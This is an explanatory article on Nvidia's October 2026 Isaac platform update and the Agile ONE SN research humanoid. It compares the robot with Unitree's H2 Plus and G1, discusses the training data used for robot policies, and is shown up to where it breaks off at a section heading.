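# Nvidia's October 2026 expansion of its Isaac robotics platform and the Agile ONE SN reference humanoid

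## What Nvidia announced in Berlin

Isaac is Nvidia's family of software, models and data for robot developers. On 21 October 2026, at its GTC conference in Berlin, Nvidia added a humanoid robot for research, a runtime (the software that connects a robot's parts while it operates), a finished version of Isaac's training framework, a library of simulated objects, a dataset of human activity and three example workflows. The Microduck, a $399 walking robot from Hugging Face and Pollen Robotics, drew more public attention than any of these.

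Agile Robots, a Munich company that otherwise produces industrial robots, makes the humanoid, which is called the Agile ONE SN. The N stands for Nvidia, and Agile Robots (2026) describes the launch as a joint one. According to Reuters' *Germany’s Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026), the two companies specified the robot's configuration together, including the hands, cameras and onboard computer. Zhaopeng Chen, the chief executive of Agile Robots, told Reuters that production would begin by the end of 2026 and that the company expected to make 1,000 to 2,000 robots the following year. That number seems to include the ONE S, a plainer model with the same body.

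The humanoid's intended buyers are universities and corporate research laboratories. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, describes the Berlin announcement as widening Nvidia's humanoid programme from academic laboratories to industrial partners. This is true of the software, which several European makers of factory robots have adopted. But the humanoid is still a research machine, and the two potential customers in the Reuters report are Stanford University and ETH Zurich.

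### The ideas behind the platform

Suppose a robot has to take a metal bracket out of a bin and set it down in a tray. The brackets lie in a heap that changes each time the robot takes one out, so an engineer can't program the arm's movements once and replay them. The robot needs a policy, which is a program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Many times a second, the policy receives the camera images and current joint angles and outputs a small movement for each joint. After the arm moves, the policy repeats the calculation with a new image. In the usual notation, the policy is a function π, and the action at time t is a(t) = π(o(t)), where o(t) stands for the robot's observations at that time.

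Developers mostly train such a policy through imitation learning, reinforcement learning, or both. In imitation learning, a person first controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) and moves perhaps a hundred brackets to the tray while a computer records the images and the person's actions. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each image is close to what the person did. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out movements without examples to copy. A numerical reward rises when a bracket lands in the tray, and training makes the movements that earned the reward more likely.

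Trial and error takes a great many attempts, most of them bad, and on a real arm the early ones would bend brackets and break fingers. Developers therefore use a simulator, a program that calculates how the arm, the bin and the brackets would move, touch and slide, and that generates the images the robot's camera would capture. A dropped bracket does no damage there, and a developer can run many copies of the bench at once. *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Docca, 2026), describes thousands of simulated robots training in parallel. But the calculation is approximate, so if the simulated brackets slide over one another more easily than real, oily ones do, the policy may learn a grip that fails at the real bench. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

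The policy described so far starts untrained and can do only one job. A pretrained robot model has already been trained on many tasks, often with data from several kinds of robot and recordings of people. GR00T is Nvidia's series of such models. Post-training is further training that fits a pretrained model to one job or one robot, here using some demonstrations of brackets going into the tray, or practice in the simulator. A network that can already reach, grasp and let go should need far fewer examples of this bin and this tray than an untrained one.

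Nvidia also offers world models, called Cosmos. A world model predicts how a scene will change, often by generating video. Given a picture of the bin and a movement of the arm, it can produce the frames that would follow. Developers can use these frames as extra training material, for instance with the bin under different lighting.

A reference design is a fixed set of hardware and software that different teams can start from, so that they can compare results and run one another's code. If two laboratories train policies for the bracket job, one with a 70% success rate and the other with 90%, but use different arms, grippers and cameras, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the policy. Spencer Huang, Nvidia's product director for robotics, told Reuters that a preconfigured robot could also spare researchers the two or three months they spend getting separately purchased components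 to work together, and that it would bring them "80% of the way there". The launch material gave a different estimate, with setup time falling from weeks to days. Both are sellers' estimates, made before any customer had received the robot.

### What was ready on the day

凤凰网's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest same-day account of the status of each item. 杨's *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN* (2026), published a week later, also lists the items and matches that account.

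| Item | Purpose | Status on 21 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agile ONE SN | Reference humanoid for robotics research | Planned for early 2027 |
| Isaac OS | Runtime that connects models, sensors, controllers and robot hardware | Introduced as open source; no availability date given |
| Isaac Lab 3.0 | Framework for training policies in simulation | Released |
| SimReady Central Library | More than 2,000 robots and factory objects ready for use in a simulator | Released on Hugging Face |
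| Human 1M | Video of human activities from three synchronised views, with 3D hand tracking | On Hugging Face, but the full dataset only for partners in Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition |
| DGX Station workflow 1 | Improving GR00T 1.7 by reinforcement learning | Released as open source |
| DGX Station workflow 2 | Training skills that need dexterous hands | Released as open source |
| DGX Station workflow 3 | Post-training Cosmos with the help of ChatGPT Astra, to generate synthetic data | Released as open source |
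| Halos integration | Linking the Agile ONE SN's own safety protocols to Nvidia's safety system | Planned, no date given |

Hugging Face, one of the companies behind the Microduck, runs the website where developers share models and datasets. A DGX Station is a computer for AI work that sits in an office rather than a data centre. ChatGPT Astra is an OpenAI model. Rojas describes the DGX Station workflows as a group that combines Astra with Isaac and Cosmos, but both Chinese inventories list Astra only under the third workflow.

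For a laboratory planning the bracket job, the Berlin announcement mainly provided software. The laboratory could install Isaac Lab 3.0 that day, look through the SimReady library for a bin and a tray, and begin training a policy for a simulated robot of its choice. It could not buy the humanoid, and only coalition members could use all of Human 1M. The safety integration was still only an intention.

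The release status of Isaac OS is less clear. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达扩展Isaac机器人开发平台，推出人形机器人参考平台及新训练框架*, a short notice published on the day of the announcement, reports that Nvidia launched it as an open-source runtime. 凤凰网 adds that it builds on Holoscan, Nvidia's software for processing sensor data in real time. Neither gives a version number or a date for the code, though both use the word "formally" (正式) when describing Isaac Lab 3.0.

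Isaac OS is also easy to confuse with Isaac ROS, an older product. ROS is Open Robotics' open framework for building robots, and Isaac ROS is a collection of packages that run ROS functions on Nvidia's graphics processors. Isaac ROS 5.0 came out only a month before the Berlin announcement, according to *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development* (Washabaugh, 2026), a report from a conference in Toronto. Developers who already work with ROS can add Isaac ROS to an existing system. Isaac OS has a different foundation, and its stated aim is to carry a policy from the simulator to the physical robot with deterministic timing, so that a command to close the gripper on a bracket arrives when it should.

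### From GR00T in 2024 to GR00T 2

Nvidia introduced GR00T in 2024 as Project GR00T. That November, Spencer Huang's *NVIDIA Advances Robot Learning and Humanoid Development With New AI and Simulation Tools* announced six workflows for the project and the general availability of Isaac Lab. The following year, an Nvidia forum post listed GR00T 1.6 and two new Cosmos models as "coming soon", Isaac Lab 2.3 as an early developer release, and Newton, a physics engine that Nvidia wrote with Google DeepMind and Disney Research, as a beta.

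The next large step came in March 2026. NVIDIA announced Cosmos 3, which it called the first world model to unify the generation of synthetic worlds, reasoning about images and the simulation of actions. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Expands Physical AI Ecosystem with New Models and Industrial Partnerships* lists Isaac Lab 3.0 among the same releases, along with a commercial licence for GR00T 1.7 and a first look at GR00T 2. (Announcements from that time put an N before the number and call the two models N1.7 and N2.)

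On 1 June, in Taipei, NVIDIA (2026) announced its first reference humanoid. The robot's hardware comes from the Chinese company Unitree, and Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Reveals Open Humanoid Robot Platform for Academic Research* gave late 2026 as the date of availability. Nvidia named four research institutions that would use the design, among them ETH Zurich and the Stanford Robotics Center. In October, at about the time the first robot was due, both universities were also among the parties interested in the second reference humanoid, the Agile ONE SN.

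GR00T 2 followed on 9 November at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas. It builds on Cosmos and is a world action model, which means it predicts how the scene will change as well as choosing movements. On 1 December, NVIDIA presented it again in Washington, among new open models for several industries.

Nvidia presented Isaac Lab 3.0 three times in 2026, first introducing it in March. By October it was "formally available" (正式可用), according to 凤凰网, with support for training on several graphics processors and a choice of physics engines, including Newton and Nvidia's own PhysX. The wording implies that the March version was preliminary. In November, The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) reported that Nvidia was introducing it "today".

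The November presentation added detail. Docca describes AI agents that set up training environments, a choice of renderers for policies that work from camera images, a library for post-training models such as GR00T with reinforcement learning, and the simulation of soft objects like cables and cloth. The post also compares the training speed with that of version 2.3. But the release it links to is numbered 3.0.0, and the choice between Newton and PhysX was already on the October list. The software therefore most likely became a finished product in October, and in November Nvidia showed it to the researchers who would use it.

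The first DGX Station workflow improves GR00T 1.7, but GR00T 2 arrived nineteen days after the Berlin announcement. A laboratory that had started post-training GR00T 1.7 for its bracket job would have had to decide before the end of November whether to continue or start again with GR00T 2. The Agile ONE SN also comes with GR00T installed, but the October reports do not specify which version buyers will get in 2027.

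### The "ChatGPT moment"

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, used the occasion to predict that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is fast approaching", as Rojas gives it in English. He gave no date, and he has a commercial interest in the prediction because Nvidia sells the computers on which robot models train and run. In June, Huang had called humanoids a "multitrillion-dollar economic opportunity" in a statement that Pulse 2.0 reprinted.

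The comparison can be tested. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with no technical training could type a request that nobody had prepared the system for and often get something useful back, without supplying examples or needing an engineer's help. Within months, a very large number of people were using it.

For robots, the equivalent would be something like this scenario. A small workshop that no developer has visited unpacks a robot, and someone tells it in ordinary words to put the brackets in the tray. The robot does this, and the next day it does a different job that nobody has demonstrated, failing so rarely that the owner can leave the room. Thousands of other owners have the same experience and are still using their robots a year later.

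The most relevant numbers so far are for GR00T 2, and they all come from Nvidia's own evaluation. Docca reports that the model completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstrations of them. That is a low bar, since a policy that dropped nine brackets and placed the tenth would meet it. With one demonstration per task, the average success rate was 71%, and with five it was 95%. Five demonstrations are very little work, and the best evidence for Huang's side is that a new job now requires so little preparation. But if the bracket job were an average one, a 95% success rate would leave 25 failures in a shift of 500 brackets, and someone would have to stand by to deal with them.

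Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe*, reports that a robot demonstration in Berlin exposed limits in motion control, instruction comprehension and stability of execution. One stage demonstration is weak evidence about a whole field, and this one came before the release of GR00T 2. Still, the workshop in the example would need all three abilities at once.

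Evidence of wide use is weaker still. According to The Robot Report, Nvidia's Rev Lebaredian said at a press briefing in the spring that the "big bang" of physical AI (the company's term for AI that acts through machines) had already arrived, and he cited $20 billion of investment in humanoid robots. Investment reflects what people expect robots to do, so the production plan for the Agile ONE S and SN is a better guide to present use. It calls for at most 2,000 machines in a year, for laboratories that develop skills factories and warehouses might use later.

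## Choosing between the two reference humanoids

A laboratory that wants a humanoid for its bracket job can choose between two Nvidia reference designs, the Agile ONE SN and the robot from June, which combines Unitree's H2 Plus body with two hands made by Sharpa. Unitree's G1 is a smaller and much cheaper humanoid. Nvidia has no reference package for the G1, but in June it promised a workflow, meaning software and worked instructions that a G1 owner can follow.

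The table's figures for the Agile ONE SN come from 凤凰网 and from Gasgoo's *Agile Robots and NVIDIA Unveil Agile ONE SN Humanoid Robot for Research* (2026). The H2 Plus figures come from its manufacturer, Unitree. Most of the G1 column comes from Humanoid Hub's *Unitree H1*, an online directory page and the weakest of these sources. A dash means the sources give no figure.

| | Agile ONE SN | H2 Plus with Sharpa hands | Unitree G1 |
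| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 1.4 m | 1.82 m | 1.32 m |
| Weight | 34, 40 or 43 kg, depending on the report | About 70 kg | – |
| Degrees of freedom, body | 31 | 31 | 23 |
| Degrees of freedom, each hand | 20 | 22 | – |
| Payload | 3 kg per arm | 7 kg per arm, 15 kg at peak | 3 kg |
| Hands | Two WUJI Hand 2, five fingers | Two Sharpa Wave, five fingers | Three or five fingers |
| Touch sensing | Yes, resolution not given | Over 1,000 sensing points per fingertip | – |
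| Cameras and other sensors | Head camera with depth, wrist cameras, 3D lidar, motion sensor | Wide-angle stereo head camera, wrist cameras, motion sensor | – |
| Onboard computer | Jetson Thor | Jetson Thor | – |
| Price | – | By quotation; listings from $95,000 to $150,000 | $16,000 to $21,000 in early 2025 |
| Delivery | Early 2027 | Late 2026 | On sale |

### What the numbers mean at the bench

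The Agile ONE SN's 31 degrees of freedom do not include its hands. Each hand adds 20, for a total of 71, which matches Agile Robots' own figure as reported in EconoTimes' *Agile Robots’ Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026). The June robot's total of 75 likewise consists of 31 for the body and 22 for each hand. According to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026), Jensen Huang said on stage in June that each Sharpa hand has 25 degrees of freedom. That would bring the June robot's total to 81, and it contradicts the written specifications of both Nvidia and Unitree.

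Unitree's robot has 31 joints, with six in each leg, seven in each arm, three in the waist and two in the head. It takes six numbers to specify a hand's position and orientation, so a seven-joint arm has one more joint than it needs to place the hand. The extra joint lets the robot move its elbow clear of a bin's rim while keeping its hand on a bracket. The Agile ONE SN also has 31 joints, but the launch reports don't break down that total, so its joints may be arranged differently.

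Either robot should suit an ordinary workbench, about 90 cm high, but the Agile ONE SN may be too short for high shelves. If both robots have shoulders where a person's would be, and the Agile ONE SN's arms are in proportion to those of the larger H2 Plus, its fingertips reach about 1.8 m above the floor, compared with roughly 2.4 m for the H2 Plus. A box on a shelf at 1.8 m would then be out of the Agile ONE SN's working range.

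In return, the smaller robot does less harm when it falls, which humanoids often do while someone is still developing their walking policy. The energy of a fall is roughly the robot's weight times the height of its centre of mass. If the centre is at half the robot's height, that comes to about 275 joules for a 40 kg Agile ONE SN and 625 for the H2 Plus. Reuters also reports that the smaller size makes the robot easier and safer for researchers to handle. *AGILOped* (Ficht, Denninger and Behnke, 2025) presents a 14.5 kg research humanoid that one person can operate without a gantry, the overhead frame that catches a falling robot. An Agile ONE SN weighs more than twice as much by any published figure, so a laboratory should still plan for a gantry or at least a second person.

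The reported weights range from 34 kg in the Reuters report to 43 kg in Gasgoo, which gives that figure for the complete robot. 凤凰网 gives 40 kg in describing the Agile ONE S body. A Sharpa hand weighs 1.3 kg, and if a Wuji hand is similar, two of them would account for most of the 3 kg difference between 凤凰网 and Gasgoo. That is a guess, and it doesn't explain the Reuters figure.

The two robots differ most in payload. Suppose each bracket weighs 200 g and a full tray holds 40 of them, or 8 kg. The Agile ONE SN can fill the tray one bracket at a time, since each arm can hold 3 kg. But it can't carry the full tray, because its two arms can lift only 6 kg together, even with the load shared perfectly. The H2 Plus's two arms are rated for 14 kg together. A laboratory that studies picking and placing small parts would lose little by choosing the smaller robot, but the payload limit would quickly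 become a problem in research on warehouse work.

The real limit could be lower than 3 kg. The launch reports do not specify whether that figure includes the hand's own weight. If it does, a 1.3 kg hand leaves 1.7 kg, enough for a large bottle of water but not for many cordless drills.

The published dimensions of the H2 Plus show why it has two payload figures, 7 kg and 15 kg. A weight at the end of a straight, horizontal arm puts a torque on the shoulder equal to mass × gravity × arm length. The upper arm and forearm together measure 0.69 m, so 7 kg produces about 47 newton-metres and 15 kg about 102, before adding the weight of the arm and hand. The strongest arm joint can deliver a peak of 120 newton-metres, so the arm can lift 15 kg briefly, but an experiment that repeats the same lift for hours should stay at 7 kg. Unitree rates the hand for 30 kg, so it doesn't limit the payload.

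Both pairs of hands have touch sensors, which matter because a closing hand hides the bracket from the head camera. A Sharpa fingertip can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, about the weight of half a gram, and measures up to 30 newtons. There is no comparable figure for the WUJI Hand 2, but 凤凰网 reports that it controls force at 1 kHz, so it can correct its grip every thousandth of a second. A bracket that slips and falls freely drops about 5 mm between two frames of an ordinary 30-frame-per-second camera, but only about 0.005 mm in one cycle of the force controller. If the touch sensors are as fast as the controller, the hand can tighten before the bracket has visibly moved, but the reports don't give the sensors' speed.

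The Agile ONE SN also has a 3D lidar, which measures distances with laser light and would help the robot map a room. The lidar is of little use on a robot that stands at one bench. Both designs have a Jetson Thor onboard computer with 128 GB of memory and the same peak speed, so the computer is not a reason to choose one over the other.

### Why share a robot at all?

Most research humanoids are closed or expensive to buy and maintain, as Ficht and colleagues point out, and laboratories have often had to build or adapt their own. A policy's output is tied to particular joints, so a policy made for one robot rarely runs on another. If a group in Zurich trains a bracket policy on an Agile ONE SN, a group at Stanford with the same robot can load the file and try it. An H2 Plus has two more joints in each hand, longer arms and cameras that view the bench from higher up, so a Stanford group using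 one would have to translate the policy's output and probably record new demonstrations.

Steve Cousins, who runs the Stanford Robotics Center, described the attraction of the June design in NVIDIA's announcement as "creating, comparing and sharing robot behaviors on physical hardware". Using the same robot removes a large source of difference between research groups, but their success rates can still differ if one group uses shinier brackets, a deeper bin or a more generous definition of success. To compare results, researchers also have to agree on these conditions. Humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA announces Isaac GR00T humanoid robot reference design* makes a similar point, that the larger test is whether researchers can turn the common platform into reproducible benchmarks.

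A more awkward problem is that there are now two reference humanoids, announced less than five months apart, and their results aren't directly comparable. Both use Nvidia's software and computer, which suits Nvidia and makes training code easier to share, but researchers still don't have a common robot body.

Even the June design can vary between buyers, because Unitree lists both the Sharpa hands and the wrist cameras as optional. A laboratory could save money by ordering an H2 Plus without them, but that robot couldn't run a policy that expects images from the wrist or sends commands to 44 finger joints. Anyone buying an H2 Plus to reproduce other people's results should check that the quotation includes the hands and the cameras.

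According to EconoTimes, Agile Robots also expects developers to transfer skills from the research robot to the Agile ONE, its full-size industrial humanoid. The shared manufacturer and software should make this easier. But a taller robot has different arm lengths and a different view, so the skills would need at least some further training. The companies have not published an experiment that shows how much.

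### Does setup fall from weeks to days?

If the laboratory bought a body, hands, cameras and a computer separately, it would have to mount the hands and find or write the software that drives them. It would then have to measure exactly where each camera sits relative to the arms, and build a simulated copy of the whole machine with the right masses and joint limits. This can easily take weeks, and a mistake in the simulated copy widens the sim-to-real gap.

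The Agile ONE SN should arrive with most of this done. Gasgoo reports that it comes with model files that load directly into Isaac Lab and Isaac Sim, Nvidia's simulator, and with a worked procedure that runs from recording demonstrations to testing on the physical robot. A drop from weeks to days is believable for this part of the job.

But a robot that has been set up still can't handle brackets. The laboratory has to arrange its bench, teach someone to teleoperate the robot, record demonstrations, train the policy and find out why it drops brackets. Factory integration shortens none of these steps. Spencer Huang estimated that researchers would save two or three months, but a setup that takes weeks can't be shortened by that much. The two estimates must cover different work, and neither comes with a list of the work included.

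The saving also depends on what a laboratory already has, and a new group with no robot gains the most. Many universities already have their own simulation and teleoperation software, according to Humanoid.guide, and a group with a working humanoid might lose time by switching. A fair test would give several comparable groups the same task, supply half of them with the reference robot and half with separately purchased parts, and time each group from delivery to its first successful run. Nobody outside the two companies can run this test before the robot goes on sale.

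Gasgoo also reports that the robot comes with GR00T 1.7. Unless Agile Robots updates the package before delivery, installing GR00T 2 will take up some of the days saved.

### Who has committed, and to what

Nvidia said in its June announcement that ETH Zurich, the Stanford Robotics Center, Ai2 (a non-profit AI research institute in Seattle) and a robotics laboratory at the University of California, San Diego "will use" the H2 Plus design. A senior researcher from each provided a supporting statement. Nvidia's own research division also plans to use the design. This is a public commitment, though it isn't proof of purchase. The announcement doesn't specify how many robots are involved or who pays for them, and its legal notice lists expectations about collaborators among the statements that may not come true.

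The wording is much weaker for the Agile ONE SN. 凤凰网 reports only that Stanford and ETH Zurich have "expressed interest" (表示兴趣), and Reuters quotes nobody from either university. Both universities are large, so the interest may not come from the groups that signed up for the June robot. Ai2 and San Diego are not among the names given in October.

Two interested universities are a small base for the plan to build 1,000 to 2,000 robots in 2027, and the companies have not published how many of these will be the Nvidia version rather than the plainer Agile ONE S. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Its total for 2023 to 2025 was 5,632, so it sold about 130 at most in the first two years. A company can evidently go from selling few humanoids to selling thousands within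 a year. But Unitree also sold over 33,000 four-legged robots in those three years, and it had a humanoid on the market for the price of a car. Agile Robots launched its first humanoid, the full-size Agile ONE, only in November 2025. The lower end of its plan looks possible if ordinary university laboratories can afford the Agile ONE SN. If it costs as much as an H2 Plus, even 1,000 would be a lot to sell to researchers.

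Agile Robots is a German manufacturer, but the hands on its reference humanoid come from Wuji, which has its business addresses in Shenzhen and Beijing. Sharpa, which makes the hands for the June robot, lists operations in Singapore, Shanghai and Mountain View, California. Agile Robots (2025) announced that it would build the full-size Agile ONE in-house in Germany, but the October reports do not specify where it will assemble the smaller robot. In June, eWeek's *Nvidia, Unitree, and Sharpa Launch New Humanoid Robot for Physical AI Research* reported that Nvidia also planned to work with humanoid makers in the United States, Europe and South Korea, so a second, European reference design was no surprise.

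### Price and delivery

It is unclear whether the June robot has reached any customer. As of early December, there is no known public report of a laboratory receiving one. Unitree's product page still carries a warning that some of the functions it shows are in development. One reseller's page, American Satellite's *Unitree H2 Plus Humanoid Robot*, labels the robot "in stock" and offers shipping within 7 to 14 business days. But that page lists a different model of hand and a far slower computer than the June robot's, so the label is poor evidence of a delivery.

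Prices are almost as uncertain. RoboStore's *Unitree H2 Plus Humanoid Robot*, a listing by Unitree's North American distributor, gave a price of $150,000 in June. American Satellite found a price of $100,000 in the data behind Unitree's shop page, which only asks buyers to contact the sales department. Humanoid.guide's *H2 Plus* gives $95,000 but marks the entry as unverified. The optional hands may explain some of the difference, but none of these figures is a firm offer. Without a price for the Agile ONE SN, a laboratory can't yet tell whether the smaller robot is also cheaper.

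The G1 is the only one of the three that a laboratory can count on getting soon. *Humanoid Robot Price Break* put its price at $16,000 with three-finger hands and $21,000 with five-finger hands in early 2025, so the price of even the cheapest H2 Plus listing would buy four. NVIDIA describes the G1 as widely used at leading institutions, so a group with one has others to exchange code with. Its 23 joints give it fewer ways to reach into a bin, and it has no advantage over the Agile ONE SN in payload or height. These limits may not matter for research on walking or for a first attempt at the bracket job.

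But Unitree has updated the G1 too, launching the G1+ in September 2026. TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026) gives its price in China as 95,000 yuan, or about $13,500 at seven yuan to the dollar. Buyers must request a quote for the education version. The G1+ has two extra joints in the neck, a new set of cameras and arm motors with 43% more torque. Nvidia promised its workflow for the G1 in June, before the G1+ launched. A policy trained on images from the old cameras may fail with images from the new ones, so a laboratory should ask whether the workflow supports the G1+ before ordering one.

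## Collecting and generating training data

Whichever humanoid it buys, the laboratory then needs examples of brackets being placed in trays. Developers of language models started with a vast amount of text already written for other purposes. They could train on it almost unchanged, because the text itself supplies the correct next word at each point. A robot policy has to learn which movement should follow from what the robot senses, and hardly anyone records the two together. The web has plenty of videos of people sorting metal parts, but they don't include the joint commands a robot would need to do the same.

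*EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that no internet-scale dataset exists for dexterous manipulation, meaning skilled work with the fingers. Recordings from robots are still scarce. Scale AI and Hugging Face released what they call the largest open robot dataset with a label for each step of a task. *FineART* (Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts its size at 40,543 recorded attempts. If an attempt lasts a minute on average, that is about 680 hours, or four months of one person's working time.

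Developers make up the shortage with teleoperation, recordings of people and generated video, as well as practice in a physics simulator.

### Teleoperation

In a typical setup, the operator wears gloves that measure finger movements and trackers that measure wrist movements, and the robot copies them. A computer stores the camera images, the robot's joint angles and the commands sent to the robot. Imitation learning needs these pairs of observations and actions, which already match the robot's body.

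The recording also contains some information about force, even without touch sensors. The robot's finger stops when it meets a bracket, but the operator's gloved finger holds nothing and can keep closing. In a simple controller, the motor's torque is proportional to the difference between the commanded and actual joint angles, τ = k(q_command − q_actual). A recording of both angles therefore shows roughly how hard the robot squeezed.

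Operators usually can't feel what the robot is gripping, so they have to judge the grip by eye and tend to work slowly and squeeze harder than necessary. A policy trained on the recordings will copy these habits. Gloves with force feedback help by letting operators feel the grip, and the touch sensors on both reference humanoids can add data about contact that the operator never felt.

Teleoperation is expensive because each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and at least an hour of a person's. Someone also has to refill the bin and restart the robot after faults. NVIDIA calls real robot data "costly and time-consuming" in its account of the first GR00T model.

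### Recording people instead

A person wearing a head-mounted camera can record a task such as sorting brackets at normal speed, without a robot. Several companies now collect this first-person video, which researchers call egocentric. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a platform on which gig workers film themselves doing physical work. Memories.ai, the start-up behind the platform, has three leading AI laboratories as customers. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* (2025) contains 100,405 hours of video from factory workers, averaging about seven hours each, which implies about 14,000 participants.

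These recordings contain less information than teleoperated ones. The video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed or what they felt, and a human hand has no motor commands to record. Developers can estimate the hand's movement from the images and convert it into robot movements. Another method, latent action pretraining, doesn't need hand tracking. A network compresses the change between two video frames into a short code and learns to predict that code, and a smaller set of robot recordings later connects the codes to motor commands. NVIDIA reports that this method used more than 181,000 unlabelled internet videos and improved performance on real tasks by 6.22%.

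### What is in Human 1M

Human 1M is Nvidia's own collection of this kind, and the "1M" in its name refers to hours. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that Nvidia has a million hours internally and has released 100,000 of them on Hugging Face. Docca also gives a figure of 100,000 hours for the open human video used to train GR00T 2.

O'Shei reports that the dataset has head tracking and language annotations as well as the three synchronised views and 3D hand tracking. The extra views help because a hand reaching into a bin often hides its own fingers from a head-mounted camera. If two cameras see the same fingertip at the same instant, software can also use the angle between their lines of sight to calculate how far away it is. The launch reports don't specify where the three cameras are placed. A rival collection, LightwheelAI's *EgoStandard*, has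 a planned 90,000 hours across its two versions, with 3D hand positions but only the view from the head.

O’Shei writes that Nvidia keeps the other 900,000 hours "behind closed doors", while 凤凰网 reports that Cosmos Coalition partners have access. The two accounts are consistent if O’Shei means that the data is closed only to the public. It is less clear whether the public tenth is a fair sample of the full dataset, or whether the full dataset has the same three views and tracking throughout.

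The licence for the public Human 1M data is also unclear. Docca calls the data "open source", but neither that post nor the other reports name the licence, which determines whether a company may sell a robot trained on the data. Build AI's dataset has the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. A laboratory with an industrial sponsor should confirm the licence terms before training on Human 1M.

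### From a human hand to a robot hand

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Nvidia, clearly explains how to turn human hand movements on video into robot movements. For example, the video might show a worker picking up a bracket between thumb and forefinger.

1. Software estimates how the head camera moved and finds 21 points on the hand in each frame, including the wrist and finger joints.
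2. It combines the two to calculate where the wrist was in the room. Without this step, a turn of the worker's head would look like a movement of the hand.
3. It expresses each wrist position W(t) relative to the first one in a short stretch of movement, ΔW(t) = W(0)⁻¹W(t). The result might be "forward 10 cm, down 5 cm, turned by 20 degrees", which means the same thing at any bench and for any arm.
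4. It searches for the robot finger angles that best reproduce the human hand's shape without bending any joint beyond its limit. Zheng and colleagues used the 22-joint Sharpa hand, the same hand that the H2 Plus reference design uses.
5. When the policy runs on the robot, the arm's controller works out which joint angles will move the wrist by the required amount.

The fourth step is a compromise, because the robot's thumb may be longer than the worker's or attached at a different angle. The software commonly minimises the sum of the squared distances between matching points on the two hands. Even a small error can leave a gap between the robot's fingertips and cause it to drop the bracket.

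Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of representing the hand during training. Policies trained on wrist movements alone did poorly, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Training on fingertip positions helped with some tasks, but small errors in those positions could produce impossible joint angles. Training on full sets of finger angles gave the most consistent results.

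Each of the Agile ONE SN's hands has 20 joints, so users would have to repeat the fourth step for that hand or train a small adapter. Nvidia has released other tools for this kind of work. EgoHand reconstructs 3D hand motion from video, and a workflow called Video to Data turns human video into simulated robot demonstrations, as Docca reports. NVIDIA (2026) also describes SOMA Retargeter, which adapts human motion to humanoid robots.

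### Does human video make robots better?

*EgoScale* is the most detailed test so far. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a policy on 20,854 hours of first-person video, then trained it further on a two-armed robot with Sharpa hands for each of five tasks: rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps, and transferring liquid with a syringe. This further training used 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task except the shirt, which had 20.

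Some versions of the policy also had an intermediate training stage, for which people and the robot performed 344 similar tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras. This produced about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. The version trained with both the large video collection and this stage did best, improving the average success rate by 54% over a policy without pretraining.

Performance also improved steadily with more video. Without the intermediate stage, average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. These scores include partial credit (picking up the tongs earns 0.4 by itself), so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts. Each policy had only about 20 trials per task, which leaves an uncertainty of around ten percentage points on a single success rate, but a rise this large across five tasks is unlikely to be due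 to chance.

Zheng and colleagues also fitted the formula L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D, where L is the error in predicting human hand movements and D is the amount of video. The paper defines D in hours, but the error would then fall below zero at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Each further reduction of about 0.002 requires doubling the amount of video, which helps explain why Nvidia wanted a million hours. The formula would still reach zero error at about three million hours, so the trend has to flatten before that.

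The same study tested how little robot data a new task needs. With a single robot demonstration, the policy folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrewed water bottles in 55%. It also had 100 human demonstrations for the shirt and for each bottle, filmed with the robot's camera arrangement, so collecting the data still took a fair amount of work. Policies without either the large video collection or the intermediate stage failed. On a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands, pretraining on human video raised success by more than 30 percentage points on two other tasks, putting a pen in a bin and plates in a rack.

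Evidence from other groups is more limited. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model pretrained only on 50,000 hours of human video and then post-trained on robot data. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, the model succeeded in 92% of attempts when the test scenes were as tidy as the training scenes, and in 69% when the scenes varied at random. These are good scores, but without a comparison to the same model trained without human video, it is unclear how much the video contributed. *EgoVerse*, by Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, presents a shared dataset assembled by researchers from Georgia Tech, Stanford, San Diego, ETH Zurich and elsewhere. Danfei Xu of Georgia Tech is a senior author of both *EgoVerse* and *EgoScale*, so the two groups overlap.

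Nvidia also trained GR00T 1.7 on more than 20,000 hours of human video, and calls such data the most scalable source of robot intelligence (NVIDIA, 2026). The case for using large amounts of it rests mainly on *EgoScale*, and a group unconnected to Nvidia should try to reproduce the rise from 0.30 to 0.71.

### Can video teach touch?

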